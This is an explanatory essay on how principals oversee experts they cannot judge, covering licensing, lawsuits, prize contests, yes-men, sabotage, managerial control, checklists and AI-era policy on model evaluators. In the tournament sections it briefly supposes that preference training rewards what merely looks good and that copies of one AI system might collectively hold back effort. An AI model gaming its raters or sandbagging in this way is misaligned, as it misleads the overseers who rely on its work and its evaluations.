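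Low prices also make each client less valuable. Undertreating a big problem saves the expert 4, whatever he charges. If he charges every client his higher price and treats them properly, each brings in an average profit of 4 per round when that price is 8, but only 2 when it is 6. Losing a client for one round therefore cancels out the gain from undertreating her at a price of 8, but it takes two rounds at a price of 6.

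Showing clients everyone's history had no significant effect on undertreatment, but it significantly increased overcharging when experts competed on price. The extra information seems to have intensified the price competition. An overseer who publishes experts' records and makes them bid for work may therefore give them less reason to protect those records.

Reputation also stopped working as the experiment neared its end. When prices were fixed, experts undertreated 28 percent of big problems in the first nine rounds but 87 percent in the last seven, when they had fewer future clients to lose.

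## Do licences and the threat of lawsuits protect clients?

Reputation can't protect an expert's first clients, because he hasn't built one yet. A licence might, because it makes him prove some skill before he treats anyone, usually by completing a course and passing an exam. It also gives him more to lose, since a licensing board can take away all his business, while a dissatisfied client can take away only her own and perhaps some of her friends'.

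Suppose a dentist earns $50,000 a year more than she could in any other job and expects to work for another 20 years. Losing her licence would cost her $1 million. If a needless filling earns her $200, the threat is enough to deter her as long as the chance of losing her licence over it is more than 1 in 5,000. In her last year before retirement, she has only $50,000 to lose, so the chance would have to be more than 1 in 250. The threat also depends on dentists being well paid, which they are partly because the licence keeps other people out.

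An exam can test whether a dentist can read an X-ray, but not whether she will be honest about what she sees. Although the dentists in Zurich were licensed, 28 percent of them recommended unnecessary fillings.

### The case for and against licensing

In a 1963 article on medical care, Arrow argued that strict entry requirements for doctors are a way to reduce patients' uncertainty about the quality of their treatment. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2020) cites a 1979 model by the economist Hayne Leland in which licensing helps when clients can't tell good experts from bad ones.

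Suppose a careful rewiring job costs the electrician $300 and is worth $400 to the household, while a careless one costs him $150 and is worth $200. Only 40 percent of electricians are careful, and households can't tell which ones. They will pay at most $280, the average value of a job. Careful electricians can't cover their costs at that price, so they leave the trade. Households then get only careless work, and each job produces a net gain of $50. If a licence keeps careless electricians out, the net gain per job is $100.

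But if the required courses and exams add more than $50 to the cost of a job, the licence does more harm than good. The licence also hurts households that don't need careful work. A family that values careful work at only $280 would have been content with the cheap job, but the law now bans that job and the careful one costs too much.

The people who set the requirements may also have a reason to make them too strict. Licensing boards often include members of the profession, who gain when fewer newcomers compete with them. New rules often exempt people who already practise, who then get the higher prices without paying for the extra training. Kleiner and Soltas (2022), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, note that this would help explain why existing workers often support licensing.

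### What licences do for home repairs

Farronato and colleagues studied an American website where people request home services such as plumbing and painting, and professionals reply with quotes. Professionals can upload proof of a licence. The website checks it, typically within about six days, and then displays a badge. Because the length of the delay was unrelated to the professional's quality, the researchers could compare quotes sent just before and just after the badge appeared.

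The badge made no significant difference to a professional's chance of getting the job. At the researchers' largest estimate, it was worth about as much as a $3 discount on a $200 job. A first customer review raised the chance of getting the job by 2.8 percentage points, which is a lot when only 7 percent of quotes led to a recorded hire.

They also surveyed 5,219 people who had recently hired someone to work on their home. Fewer than 1 percent listed the licence among their three main reasons for choosing that person. About 61 percent knew that the person was licensed, but half of them found out only when they signed the contract.

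Clients who ignore the licence badge could still benefit if the law has already kept the worst electricians out of the market. To test this, Farronato and colleagues compared states with stricter and looser requirements for the same occupation. They combined fees, exams, training and experience into a single score. One standard deviation on this score is roughly the difference between the rules for pest controllers in Oregon and those for plumbers in Rhode Island. Both must pass two exams, but the plumbers also need five years of experience and pay $737 in fees rather than $206.

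An increase of that size went with 2.2 percent fewer quotes and 3.2 percent higher prices. Customers were no more likely to give five stars or to use the website again. Most of the earlier research that Farronato and colleagues review also found that stricter licensing of electricians, dentists, accountants and other workers left quality unchanged or made it worse.

However, a customer can give five stars to an electrician who has left a dangerous connection behind the wall. Farronato and colleagues acknowledge that their data would miss faults that customers can't see, harm to other people, and rare but disastrous mistakes. These are the main reasons for licensing electricians, so the results are stronger evidence about the cost of strict rules than about their benefits.

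### Are the higher prices worth paying?

Kleiner and Soltas tried to weigh the costs of licensing against its benefits. About one in five employed American adults has an occupational licence, and states often differ in which occupations require one. Dental assistants, for example, need a licence in Minnesota but not in Wisconsin. Kleiner and Soltas used these differences to estimate what happens when a state goes from licensing nobody in an occupation to licensing everybody.

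Licensing raised wages by 15 percent and reduced the number of people working in the occupation by 29 percent. Clients valued the licensed work more, but this made up for only 80 percent of the increase in price. Workers lost more than clients did, because their higher wages covered only about 60 percent of the cost of the required training. Licensing reduced the total benefit to workers and clients by about 12 percent.

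This calculation estimates quality from what clients are willing to pay, so it also misses improvements they don't notice. Kleiner and Soltas accept that licensing may be justified where clients undervalue training or where bad work endangers others, such as people walking past a building site.

Kleiner and Soltas's main estimates don't apply to doctors or lawyers, who need a licence in every state. They found that licensing tended to raise clients' willingness to pay by more in occupations that more states license. If that trend holds for occupations that every state licenses, licensing them raises willingness to pay by 50 percent and does more good than harm. That is a long extrapolation, since no state lets unlicensed doctors practise for comparison.

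### When licensing saved lives

Deaths are a better measure of quality than ratings or prices because they don't depend on what clients notice. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) studied American midwives between 1900 and 1940, when states and cities introduced licensing at different times. Requiring a licence reduced maternal deaths by 7 to 8 percent and may have slightly reduced infant deaths. Anderson and colleagues call this the strongest evidence so far that licensing can improve clients' health.

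A licence can also increase the supply of experts if the law previously kept them out. The economist Kiser studied American births from 1989 to 2021 and found that home births rose by 20 to 30 percent when states began licensing midwives who were not nurses, with little sign of any effect on the health of mothers or babies. Hall and Horwitz argue in *Midwifery Licensing* that states raise costs and make care harder to get when they stop midwives from working independently. The same profession can therefore have too little regulation in one period and too much in another.

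All of this research concerns who may enter an occupation, so it provides little evidence on whether the threat of losing a licence keeps people honest once they are in. Such a threat does little unless someone checks the work. Many pollution auditors in Gujarat, for example, filed false reports even though they risked losing their certificates.

### How does a court judge an expert?

Courts examine an expert's work only after something has gone wrong. A patient has to suspect a mistake and then prove it to a judge or jury who may know no more medicine than she does.

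The court therefore usually relies on other doctors to explain what a competent doctor would have done. In American cases, each side typically finds and pays its own experts, so they, like an auditor whom the factory chooses, have some reason to please whoever hired them. The court also judges the doctor largely by what other doctors do. If most of them order an unnecessary scan, ordering it is the safe choice, and a doctor who skips it may have to defend the decision.

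Patients are also much more likely to sue over too little care than too much. Someone whose doctor missed a tumour will probably find out eventually, but someone who had a needless scan may just feel reassured. Suppose a scan costs $500 and finds a dangerous condition in one patient in 10,000, and finding it early is worth $1 million to that patient. The average benefit is $100, so the scan isn't worth its cost. But if missing the condition leads to a lawsuit that does the doctor $200,000 worth of harm in expenses, lost time and worry, ordering the scan is worth $20 to the doctor on average. When an insurer pays for the scan, the doctor has good reason to order it. Care that doctors provide mainly to avoid being sued is called defensive medicine.

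### Patients who couldn't sue

Defensive medicine is hard to measure because there are few places where some patients can sue and similar patients can't (NBER, *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued*, 2018). In *Defensive Medicine* (2019), Frakes and Gruber found one such place, the US military's health system.

| Patient | Treated at a military hospital | Treated at a civilian hospital |
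|---|---|---|
| On active duty | Can't sue | Can sue |
| Family member | Can sue | Can sue |

If active-duty patients get unusually little care only in military hospitals, their inability to sue is a likely reason. They may need less care than their families because they are fitter, but that should also show in civilian hospitals. If the reason were that military hospitals are more frugal, families treated there should get less care too. Frakes and Gruber also used the closure of hospitals on military bases, which changed where patients went for reasons unrelated to their health.

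Researchers estimated that hospitals spent about 5 percent less on inpatients who couldn't sue, with no measurable harm to the patients. Much of the difference seems to have come from fewer diagnostic tests, according to *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*, an interview about the research. We would expect this if doctors order some tests mainly to protect themselves.

Frakes and Gruber call their evidence suggestive. The true effect could be larger, because doctors who treat soldiers and their families on the same ward may form one set of habits for both. Still, 5 percent is a modest saving for a rule that removes the right to sue altogether, and milder reforms would probably save less. RevCycleIntelligence, a trade publication, cites a 2009 Congressional Budget Office estimate that an aggressive package of liability reforms would cut costs by only 0.3 percent.

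If soldiers did no worse without the right to sue, the threat of a lawsuit can't have been preventing much serious undertreatment in those hospitals. This doesn't show that patients would be safe if no doctor could be sued. Military doctors had other reasons to be careful, since they answered to superiors and had licences to protect, and a study of average outcomes could miss rare disasters.

### Licences for AI developers and evaluators

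The US government has begun to use something like a licence for AI models. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models before their release. Lawfare, a legal publication, reports that the final order set the access period at 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft. The order does not require a licence or advance approval (Skadden, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, 2026). But the same month, the government used export controls to make the AI company Anthropic withdraw its Fable and Mythos models, which returned in July. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is now voluntary in name only. The government reportedly completed the framework in August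 without publishing it, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, notes that it is unclear even which models it covers. Early access may help officials stop a dangerous release, but the public can't know what standard an approved model has met.

Congress is also considering rules for the organisations that evaluate AI developers. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would have the Commerce Department license them, and Fathom, which supports the bill, says the government could revoke a licence if an evaluator's work proved unreliable. A rival draft by Anthropic, leaked in October, would only require evaluators to register. It would let developers pay evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The Commerce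 Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and the court would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators, according to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. Anthropic has promised to revise the draft's wording on state laws. Hashim quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock, who warns that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. Gujarat's experience supports his concern, but it also suggests that a licence may not be enough if developers can still choose a lenient evaluator.

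## Can a principal get good work by making experts compete for a prize?

Licensing boards and courts have to decide how good an expert's work must be. In a tournament, pay depends on rank and not on absolute performance, so the principal only has to judge whose work is better. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, argued that this can be much easier to find out. Companies can count what a salesperson sells and pay accordingly, but they can't measure what each manager would achieve as chief executive, so they compare the candidates and promote one. The winner's salary may triple on the day she is promoted, even though her skills haven't changed. Lazear and Rosen see the raise as a prize that makes managers work harder for years before anyone wins it.

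### How big must the prize be?

Suppose two engineers each inspect half of a town's bridges, and the town pays *W*₁ to the one whose work it judges better and *W*₂ to the other. An engineer who puts in effort *e* gets a score of *e* plus luck, which includes the town's mistakes in judging. She wins if her lead in effort is greater than her rival's lead in luck.

A little more effort therefore matters only if the contest would otherwise be almost a tie. Let *g* be the probability density of the difference between the two engineers' luck. If they are equally able, they choose the same effort, and a small increase raises an engineer's chance of winning by *g*(0) per unit. She keeps working harder until the gain no longer covers *C*′(*e*), the cost of one more unit:

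(*W*₁ − *W*₂) × *g*(0) = *C*′(*e*)

If each engineer's luck follows a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*, then *g*(0) = 1/(2*σ*√π), or about 0.28/*σ*. Doubling *σ* halves the incentive.

Suppose each unit of effort is worth $100 to the town and the engineer's total cost is $5*e*², so one more unit costs her $10*e*. The town would like 10 units from each engineer. If *σ* is 5, it needs a prize gap of $1,772. It could pay $1,886 to the winner and $114 to the loser, an average of $1,000. If the town judges so badly that *σ* is 10, the same prizes produce only 5 units from each engineer.

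A gap of $3,545 between the winner's and loser's pay would restore the lost effort, but the town would have to charge the loser $772 to keep average pay at $1,000. If the town can't charge losers, it must pay the winner $3,545, which raises average pay to $1,772.

The contest is more attractive when some of the luck affects both engineers alike. A wet winter, for example, may hide cracks on every bridge, which lowers both scores without changing who wins. The town could instead pay a bonus to any engineer who reaches a fixed target. The table shows the bonus or prize gap needed to get 10 units of effort if the target is the score the town expects.

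| | Fixed target | Contest |
|---|---|---|
| Only individual luck | $1,253 | $1,772 |
| Shared luck four times as variable | $5,168 | $1,772 |

Without shared luck, the contest does worse than an individual contract because it adds the rival's luck to the engineer's own. *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts* shows that when workers dislike risk, the best tournament does worse than the best individual contracts if there is no shared luck, but better if there is enough. American poultry companies similarly pay farmers according to how their flocks compare with others raised at about the same time, since bad weather affects them all.

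Unequal skill weakens the incentive. If one engineer starts 10 points ahead in the example, close finishes become rarer and each engineer's incentive falls by 63 percent. Lazear and Rosen suggest handicaps when everyone knows the contestants' abilities, but a town that can't judge inspections may not know which engineer to handicap.

### When the judge rewards what looks good

So far the town's mistakes have been random. But if officials consistently prefer reports with plenty of photographs and confident summaries, the contest rewards engineers for producing those.

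Suppose a unit of effort spent on presentation adds one point to the score, while a unit spent on careful inspection adds only a fifth of a point because officials miss the rest. With the original prizes, presentation earns the engineer $100 per unit and inspection earns $20. If both take time from the same working hours, she spends all of them on presentation. A larger prize only makes her put more effort into presentation. Neither engineer gains an advantage, because both reports look equally good.

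Preference training, which trains an AI model towards the answers that human or automated raters prefer, resembles such a contest.

A judge can also reward agreement with her own opinion. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that workers whose pay depends on a supervisor's subjective evaluation have a reason to echo her views, even if she isn't vain. If she knows something about the right answer, a report that contradicts her is some evidence of careless work, so a worker can look diligent by guessing what she believes and reporting that. Prendergast found that a firm may do better without incentive pay, because its workers then report more honestly. Ewerhart and Schmitz, in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, replied that a well-designed contract can secure both effort and honesty.

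Competition can turn experts into yes-men even when they want what is best for the client. In *The Dark Side of Competitive Pressure*, Cummins and Nyman (2002) model two advisers who each propose one of two investments and share in the profits. The client picks a proposal without seeing the evidence behind it.

Suppose the client is 70 percent sure that a dot-com is the better investment, and each adviser's private evidence is right 75 percent of the time. An adviser without a rival would always follow the evidence, so the client would get the better investment 75 percent of the time. When two advisers compete, one who proposes the unpopular investment risks losing the client to the other. By Cummins and Nyman's formulas, an adviser whose evidence favours the unpopular investment proposes the dot-com anyway 60 percent of the time. The client then gets the better investment only 72 percent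 of the time.

If she were only 60 percent sure, both advisers would be honest and she would choose correctly about 79 percent of the time. Her better information makes her worse off because the advisers give it more weight. Cummins and Nyman note that she could avoid this problem by hiding her opinion, and that the problem shrinks as the number of advisers grows or as their evidence becomes much better than hers.

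Nyman and Cummins (2007), in *Yes-Men in Tournaments*, found the same pressure in contests for promotion, especially when the supervisor has a strong opinion and later learns little about who was right. They suggest having a committee judge the contestants, so that each judge's opinion matters less. Larger prizes can also help in their model, unlike in the inspection-report example.

An adviser may favour a proposal that looks good over a better one even when he has no rival. In *Pandering to Persuade*, Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013) model an adviser who mostly shares the principal's preferences but places no value on rejecting every project. He sometimes recommends the project that looks better, even when both would gain more from another, because he fears she would reject the better one.

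### Do prizes make people work harder?

Prize contests usually produce good work when the scoring is objective. Bull, Schotter and Weigelt (1987) tested the theory in *Tournaments and Piece Rates*, running ten experiments in which 225 students chose effort levels with known costs. According to a presentation of the same name by Preuß, Schweda and Worch, average effort approached the predicted level when contestants were equal, but individual choices varied widely. The variance was less than a third of that in any of the contests when students earned a piece rate, a fixed payment per unit of output. A principal who runs one contest may therefore get much more or much less effort than the theory predicts.

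Professional golfers respond to prizes too. The economists Ronald Ehrenberg and Michael Bognanno found in 1990 that an extra $100,000 in total prize money was associated with tournament scores about one stroke better per player. But golf is a favourable case for prizes because anyone can count the strokes.

### Contestants as judges

A principal who can't judge experts' work might have them compete for a prize and judge one another. Such contests are common in universities, the arts and companies, and they use the contestants' expertise but give them many opportunities to cheat (Dufwenberg, Görlitz and Gravert, 2024, *Peer Evaluation Tournaments*).

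Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2010), in *Tournaments and Office Politics*, measured how much damage this can do. They had 160 students prepare letters and hand-address the envelopes for half an hour, in groups of eight. Some students earned $1 per envelope, adjusted for quality. Others earned the same plus $25 for whoever produced the most. In both cases only the supervisor's assessment affected pay. In a third version with the same bonus, pay depended on the average assessment of the supervisor and the seven rivals. A postal worker later assessed all the envelopes independently. The 2007 working paper gives these averages per student:

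| | Piece rate | Contest judged by supervisor | Contest judged mostly by rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envelopes produced | 13.7 | 14.8 | 12.3 |
| Adjusted for quality by the postal worker | 11.1 | 12.3 | 9.6 |
| Adjusted for quality by the other students | 11.7 | 11.3 | 7.6 |

The contest increased output when the supervisor judged the work and reduced output when rivals helped judge it. Rivals mostly marked down quality, which is more subjective than a count, but in nine cases a student reported that a rival had produced nothing. The larger problem was that students worked less because they expected unfair assessments. Only 60 percent of those judged by rivals expected an accurate count, and the fall in output disappeared once the researchers accounted for this expectation.

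Even the fairly judged contest was expensive. The $25 bonus produced about nine extra quality-adjusted envelopes per group, at a cost of about $3.70 each, including the piece rate.

### Sabotage and collusion

Contestants can also win by making their rivals' work worse. In an experiment reported in *Sabotage in Tournaments* (Harbring and Irlenbusch, 2009), a principal set prizes for three agents, who then chose how hard to work and how much to sabotage. One unit of sabotage reduced the output of both rivals by one unit.

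If the agents care only about money, the model predicts that each will exert effort equal to 7/24 of the prize gap and sabotage equal to 1/12 of it. With a gap of 120, each agent exerts 35 units of effort and 10 of sabotage. Each agent has two rivals, and their sabotage destroys 20 of those 35 units.

In the experiment with 336 students, both effort and sabotage rose with the prize gap. Students sabotaged less when the instructions used the word "sabotage" instead of neutral terms. They also sabotaged less when everyone, including the principal, could exchange messages, because groups agreed on equal pay and higher output. Principals chose contests more often when sabotage was impossible, according to the published version.

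Sabotage is hard to observe in workplaces because people hide it. Carpenter and colleagues cite a survey of Australian manufacturing in which workers put less effort into helping one another when promotion incentives were strong. They also describe a study in which football teams with more to gain from winning put more effort into both scoring and dirty play, and the number of goals did not change.

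Contestants can instead agree to work less. If both bridge inspectors do no work, each still has an even chance of the larger fee and saves $500 worth of effort. The deal is fragile because either could gain about $360 on average by secretly working. It is more likely to last if they can watch each other or expect to compete again. Copies of one AI system might all hold back effort without making a deal.

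The economists Oriana Bandiera, Iwan Barankay and Imran Rasul found something similar on a British fruit farm, where pay per kilo fell as the group's average output rose, so a fast picker cost everyone else money. When the farm switched to ordinary piece rates, average productivity rose by at least 50 percent. Under the old system, workers had held back more when they worked beside friends, and only where they could see one another.

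### When can a non-expert run a contest?

Contests suit work that is hard to do but easy to test. In 2004, the US defence research agency DARPA offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could cross a desert course of about 140 miles. No vehicle got further than eight miles. The next year, five vehicles finished a similar course, and the fastest won $2 million. The organisers could pick the winner by timing the vehicles, without understanding their software.

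But such a prize rewards only what the test measures. In 2009 Netflix paid $1 million to a team that had improved the company's predictions of customers' film ratings by 10 percent. The test was hard to game because it used ratings the contestants couldn't see. Netflix still never used the full winning system, because the extra accuracy didn't justify the engineering work.

Contests work badly for most credence goods. Two garages can't both repair the same cooler, and if they repair different cars, the drivers still can't tell which garage did unnecessary work. Two surgeons could compete by each recommending a treatment, but a patient who can't judge the recommendations may choose the surgeon who sounds more confident or agrees with what she has read. A client could compare two investment advisers' results after ten years, but luck would decide much of the outcome.

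A principal can sometimes limit the prize to the part of the work she can check. For example, a town could offer engineers a prize for finding the most serious cracks in its bridges. Engineers can show officials the cracks they find, so the prize would encourage careful inspection, provided officials can tell a serious crack from a trivial one. But engineers have no comparable evidence to show when they report that a bridge is sound.

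## How do managers oversee specialists whose job they could not do?

A manager may have little control over specialists even when she can watch them every day, give them orders and influence their pay. The sociologist Michel Crozier found an example in France's state tobacco factories, which he began studying in 1956 (Musselin, 2024, *Michel Crozier*).

Rules covered almost everything in these factories. Seniority determined who got which job, and supervisors mostly checked that people followed the rules. But no rule could determine when a machine would break down or how long it would stay broken. Each workshop had about a dozen maintenance workers, hired through difficult practical tests, and only they could repair the machines. They protected this position by sharing what they knew only by word of mouth. The written instructions and drawings had disappeared from the factories, and a supervisor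 could not tell whether a repair needed an hour or a day.

Crozier, in *The Bureaucratic System of Organization*, argues that when nearly everything is predictable, whoever controls the remaining uncertainty has power over everyone it affects. In the workshops he describes, most supervisors had stopped caring, rarely held strong opinions and took no pride in their work. The director had to decide workshop problems he could not know at first hand. When things went badly, managers wrote more rules, but this strengthened the specialists' position, because their work was the part nobody could write rules for.

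In *Actors and Systems* (1980), Crozier and Friedberg add that an organisation can counterbalance this power by creating other uncertainties, for example over who has authority. Managers could also try to end the monopoly by having someone write a new repair manual and training other workers to use it. Such attempts can go wrong. Colmellere describes a workshop where managers put a machine's repair at risk by using it to restore their authority.

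### Results, behaviour or shared values

In 1979 the management scholar William Ouchi proposed that the right kind of control depends on whether the manager can measure results and whether she understands how the work produces them.

| | Results are easy to measure | Results are hard to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Manager understands the process | Check results or behaviour | Check behaviour |
| Manager does not understand the process | Check results | Choose people carefully and rely on shared values |

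The owner of a boutique may not know how her buyer picks clothes that will sell, but she can count how many do. The manager of a tin can plant knows how the machines should run and can see whether workers are running them that way. The head of a research laboratory can't use either method, because she can't write instructions for having a good idea and it may take ten years to find out whether an idea was good. Ouchi's answer was to select researchers carefully and rely on long training and shared customs to guide them, which he called clan control.

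Values are hard to observe too, and a group may share values that don't serve the organisation. Crozier found that people in the tobacco factories were under strong pressure to support their own group, whatever they thought in private. A manager who relies on a clan needs some reason to believe that its members are loyal to the organisation as well as to each other.

Kathleen Eisenhardt tested part of this reasoning in a 1985 study of how shops paid their sales staff. Shops were more likely to pay a salary rather than commission when the work was routine enough for a manager to specify. This fits the theory, but any shop can count its sales, so we can infer little about the laboratory from it.

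In 1997 Anurag Sharma argued that economists' usual account of principals and agents leaves out what is special about professionals. It often assumes that a principal who watches the agent can tell whether he is doing the job properly. A hospital manager could watch a surgeon all day and still not know. Sharma suggested that four things restrain professionals instead: their own conscience, their colleagues in the profession, the organisation that employs them and their clients. His article was theoretical, and the evidence on licensing and reputation suggests that the last three are often weak.

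### Why an uninformed boss approves what is proposed

A boss who can't judge a proposal still has the right to reject it. In 1997 the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole called this right formal authority and separated it from real authority, which belongs to whoever actually makes the decision. In their model, a boss and a specialist each try to find out which of several projects is best. Some would be disastrous, so a boss who has learned nothing will not pick one at random. If she and the specialist usually want the same thing, she does best to approve whatever he proposes.

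The boss's knowledge also affects how hard the specialist works. If she is likely to know the answer already, his research will rarely matter. Suppose her favourite project is worth 100 to her and the specialist's favourite is worth 80 on average. With a boss who never knows anything, he finds the answer 90 percent of the time, and his success rate falls in proportion to the chance that she will decide for herself. Aghion and Tirole's formulas then give these results:

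| Decisions the boss can work out herself | Specialist's success rate | Average value to the boss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 72 |
| 25% | 68% | 65.5 |
| 50% | 45% | 68 |
| 75% | 23% | 79.5 |
| All | 0% | 100 |

A boss who understands a quarter of the decisions does worse than one who understands none, because she loses more by discouraging the specialist than she gains by correcting him. She has to understand about 61 percent of them to be better off than if she understood none, even if learning takes no effort or money. Knowing a little also hurt the laptop owners who guessed the fault, but it made their specialists dishonest rather than lazy.

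A manager could promise not to overrule a specialist, but she would be tempted to break the promise whenever she knew of a better option. Aghion and Tirole point out that her promise is more believable if she has too many subordinates to examine anyone's work closely.

This argument depends on the boss and the specialist mostly wanting the same thing. If the specialist's favourite project were worth only 20 to the boss, knowing more would always help her, because she would lose little when he stopped trying. A manager therefore needs some idea of how far a specialist's interests differ from hers before deciding whether to learn more about his work or leave him alone.

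### Do bosses need the skill themselves?

Workers seem to prefer a boss who could do their job. Benjamin Artz, Amanda Goodall and Andrew Oswald examined American and British surveys in 2017 and found that a supervisor's technical competence was the strongest predictor of job satisfaction among the factors they considered. Workers who stayed in the same job also became more satisfied when their supervisor's competence rose. But some of the measures came from the workers themselves, and people who are happy at work may think better of their boss. Specialists may also be satisfied because their boss never asks them awkward questions.

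In 2011 Goodall studied the top 100 American hospitals in each of three specialities (cancer, digestive disorders and heart disease) and found that those with a doctor as chief executive had quality scores about 25 percent higher than those run by professional managers. This may be because a doctor knows which equipment is worth buying or which surgeon to hire. But good hospitals may also find it easier to attract doctors who want to lead them, and we can learn little about ordinary hospitals from a comparison among the best. Goodall presented the result as a correlation and did not claim that appointing a doctor would improve a hospital.

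Public bodies that buy complex work from contractors face a harder version of the problem, because the specialists work for another organisation. In 2002 the US Coast Guard hired a joint venture of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman to modernise its fleet, and left much of the management to the companies because it had too few staff to do it. One of the first jobs was to lengthen eight patrol boats from 110 to 123 feet. The hulls buckled, and the Coast Guard withdrew all eight boats in 2006. The next year it announced that it would take over management of the programme and began to rebuild its staff.

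Francesco Decarolis and colleagues found that less competent American federal offices had longer delays and larger cost overruns on their contracts. They used deaths among officials, which changed how competent an office was for reasons unrelated to its contracts. This is better evidence than a single failure, which can't prove that more expertise would have prevented it. The officials did not have to be able to build a road or write the software themselves, but they had to know enough to draw up a contract and notice when it was going wrong.

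### What a checklist can do

Someone with less skill can sometimes supervise a job if an expert has first broken it into steps. In *Reducing Moral Hazard in Employment Relationships* (2013), Jackson and Schneider report an experiment at 11 American garages with the same owner. At three of them, chosen at random, the owner asked mechanics to fill in a checklist of parts while inspecting cars, and had a supervisor collect the forms every week. Before the experiment, the mechanics knew about such checklists, which are common in the trade, but none of them used one.

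During the experiment, which lasted about a month in most garages, mechanics completed a checklist for 33 percent of cars. Average revenue across all cars rose by 20 percent. Revenue from the cars with checklists would have had to rise by about 60 percent to account for the whole increase, so mechanics may have inspected some of the other cars more carefully too. When the supervisor stopped collecting the forms, the mechanics stopped using them and revenue fell to its earlier level.

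The mechanics did not keep using the checklist, as they would have if their only problem had been forgetfulness. Jackson and Schneider calculate that thorough inspections paid off for the firm but not for the mechanics, who did the extra work and received only a share of the revenue. The checklist worked because someone looked at it, and that person did not need to know how to inspect a car.

Jackson and Schneider also compared the checklists with higher commissions. The checklists raised revenue as much as increasing the average commission from 17.6 to about 19.3 percent would. Mechanics worked longer and did more repairs when they used checklists, whereas a higher commission led them to do about as many repairs as before but shift towards those that brought in more money. The checklists raised revenue most among mechanics on high commissions, so the two methods seem to work well together.

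These results measure success from the garage owner's point of view. Mechanics usually missed at least one planted defect in Schneider's undercover visits, so a checklist probably uncovers some real faults. But the checklist experiment did not test whether the cars needed the extra repairs, and drivers might not welcome a method that helps mechanics sell more of them.

A checklist also lets a junior person check a senior one. Jackson and Schneider mention a programme in Michigan's intensive care units in which nurses could intervene if a doctor skipped a step. A nurse could notice the skipped step without being able to perform the procedure.

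However, a checklist covers only what its author thought of, so it suits inspecting brakes better than designing them. French civil servants have sometimes gone on strike by obeying every rule to the letter, which brings the work almost to a halt. Crozier takes this as evidence that rules can't cover everything and that managers depend on their workers' goodwill.

### Complaints and small steps

An overseer can also wait for someone to complain. In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz argued that the US Congress supervised government agencies largely in this way, although critics thought it neglected that duty. Congress relied more on "fire alarms", rules that let citizens and interest groups see what an agency was doing and object to it. It did few "police patrols", in which it would check a sample of an agency's work for problems. Relying on complaints saved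 politicians time, because the people who complained did the searching and usually understood the matter better.

Complaints can replace routine inspections only where the people harmed by bad work can recognise it. A factory that loses its permit will complain, but a dental patient won't complain about a needless filling, nor will people living near a bridge that an engineer wrongly reported as sound. A lack of complaints may mean that nothing is wrong or that nobody has noticed. Organised groups also complain more than scattered ones.

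If nobody can recognise bad work early, the manager can at least limit how much money she risks on it. Suppose a company is considering a $1 million software project with a 40 percent chance of being useless. If it pays for everything at once, it wastes $400,000 on average. It could instead spend the first $200,000 on a prototype, so that the manager has to judge only whether the prototype works. If the prototype exposes three out of four bad projects, the average waste falls to $160,000.

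Investors in young companies do something similar. The economist Paul Gompers found in 1995 that venture capitalists provided money in shorter stages when a company's assets were mostly intangible and so harder to value or resell. The method is weaker when specialists can choose the order of the work, because they may do the easy parts first, and the project then seems to be going well until most of the money is gone.

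### Asking for an explanation

When overseers can't judge work, they often count it instead. In *How Will We Judge?*, Fortnow (2026) repeats a joke that university deans can't read but can count. The number of papers a researcher writes was always a poor measure, and it is much worse now that AI can write them. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has responded by asking authors to show that they understand their own work.

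STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems, even for people who don't understand the problem or why it matters. The two previous conferences received about 800 submissions each, and the 99-member committee expected between 1,200 and 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules. It also worried about talks by authors who couldn't answer basic questions. After long debates, the committee voted for several rules, which it calls experiments. Each author may submit at most five papers, under their own name and in public. Authors and reviewers may use AI but should disclose how.

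Every paper also needs a 20-to-30-minute video in which at least one author explains it. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow authors to use AI to prepare the slides, but a human author must appear and give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper just because the talk is poor.

This arrangement puts most of the work on the authors. STOC's public list shows 1,665 submissions, so watching every video would take about 700 hours, or seven for each committee member. Reviewers can watch only the videos for papers that make them suspicious, but every author has to prepare as if someone will watch. The limit of five papers probably helped less, since it can't stop many new authors from submitting one paper each. ICLR, a machine learning conference, instead limits submissions from teams that include no reviewer. Such papers did only about half as well as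 those with authors on the programme committee, even after ICLR had rejected a quarter of them without a full review, but many were excellent. Choosing authors by their standing, as Ouchi's clan would, can therefore shut out good work.

In *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), Fortnow expects the video to show whether at least one author understands the paper, and to discourage people from generating papers with a few prompts. He thinks faking the whole video with AI would be too expensive for now, but he worries that judging papers by their videos will hurt authors who aren't native English speakers.

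A recorded talk can't show whether an author can answer questions, which was one of the committee's main concerns. An author can rehearse it or read a script someone else wrote. Fortnow recommends a stricter test for hiring, proposed by a group of theorists. Departments would consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, and would test the candidate's understanding in person, for example with a talk at the blackboard.

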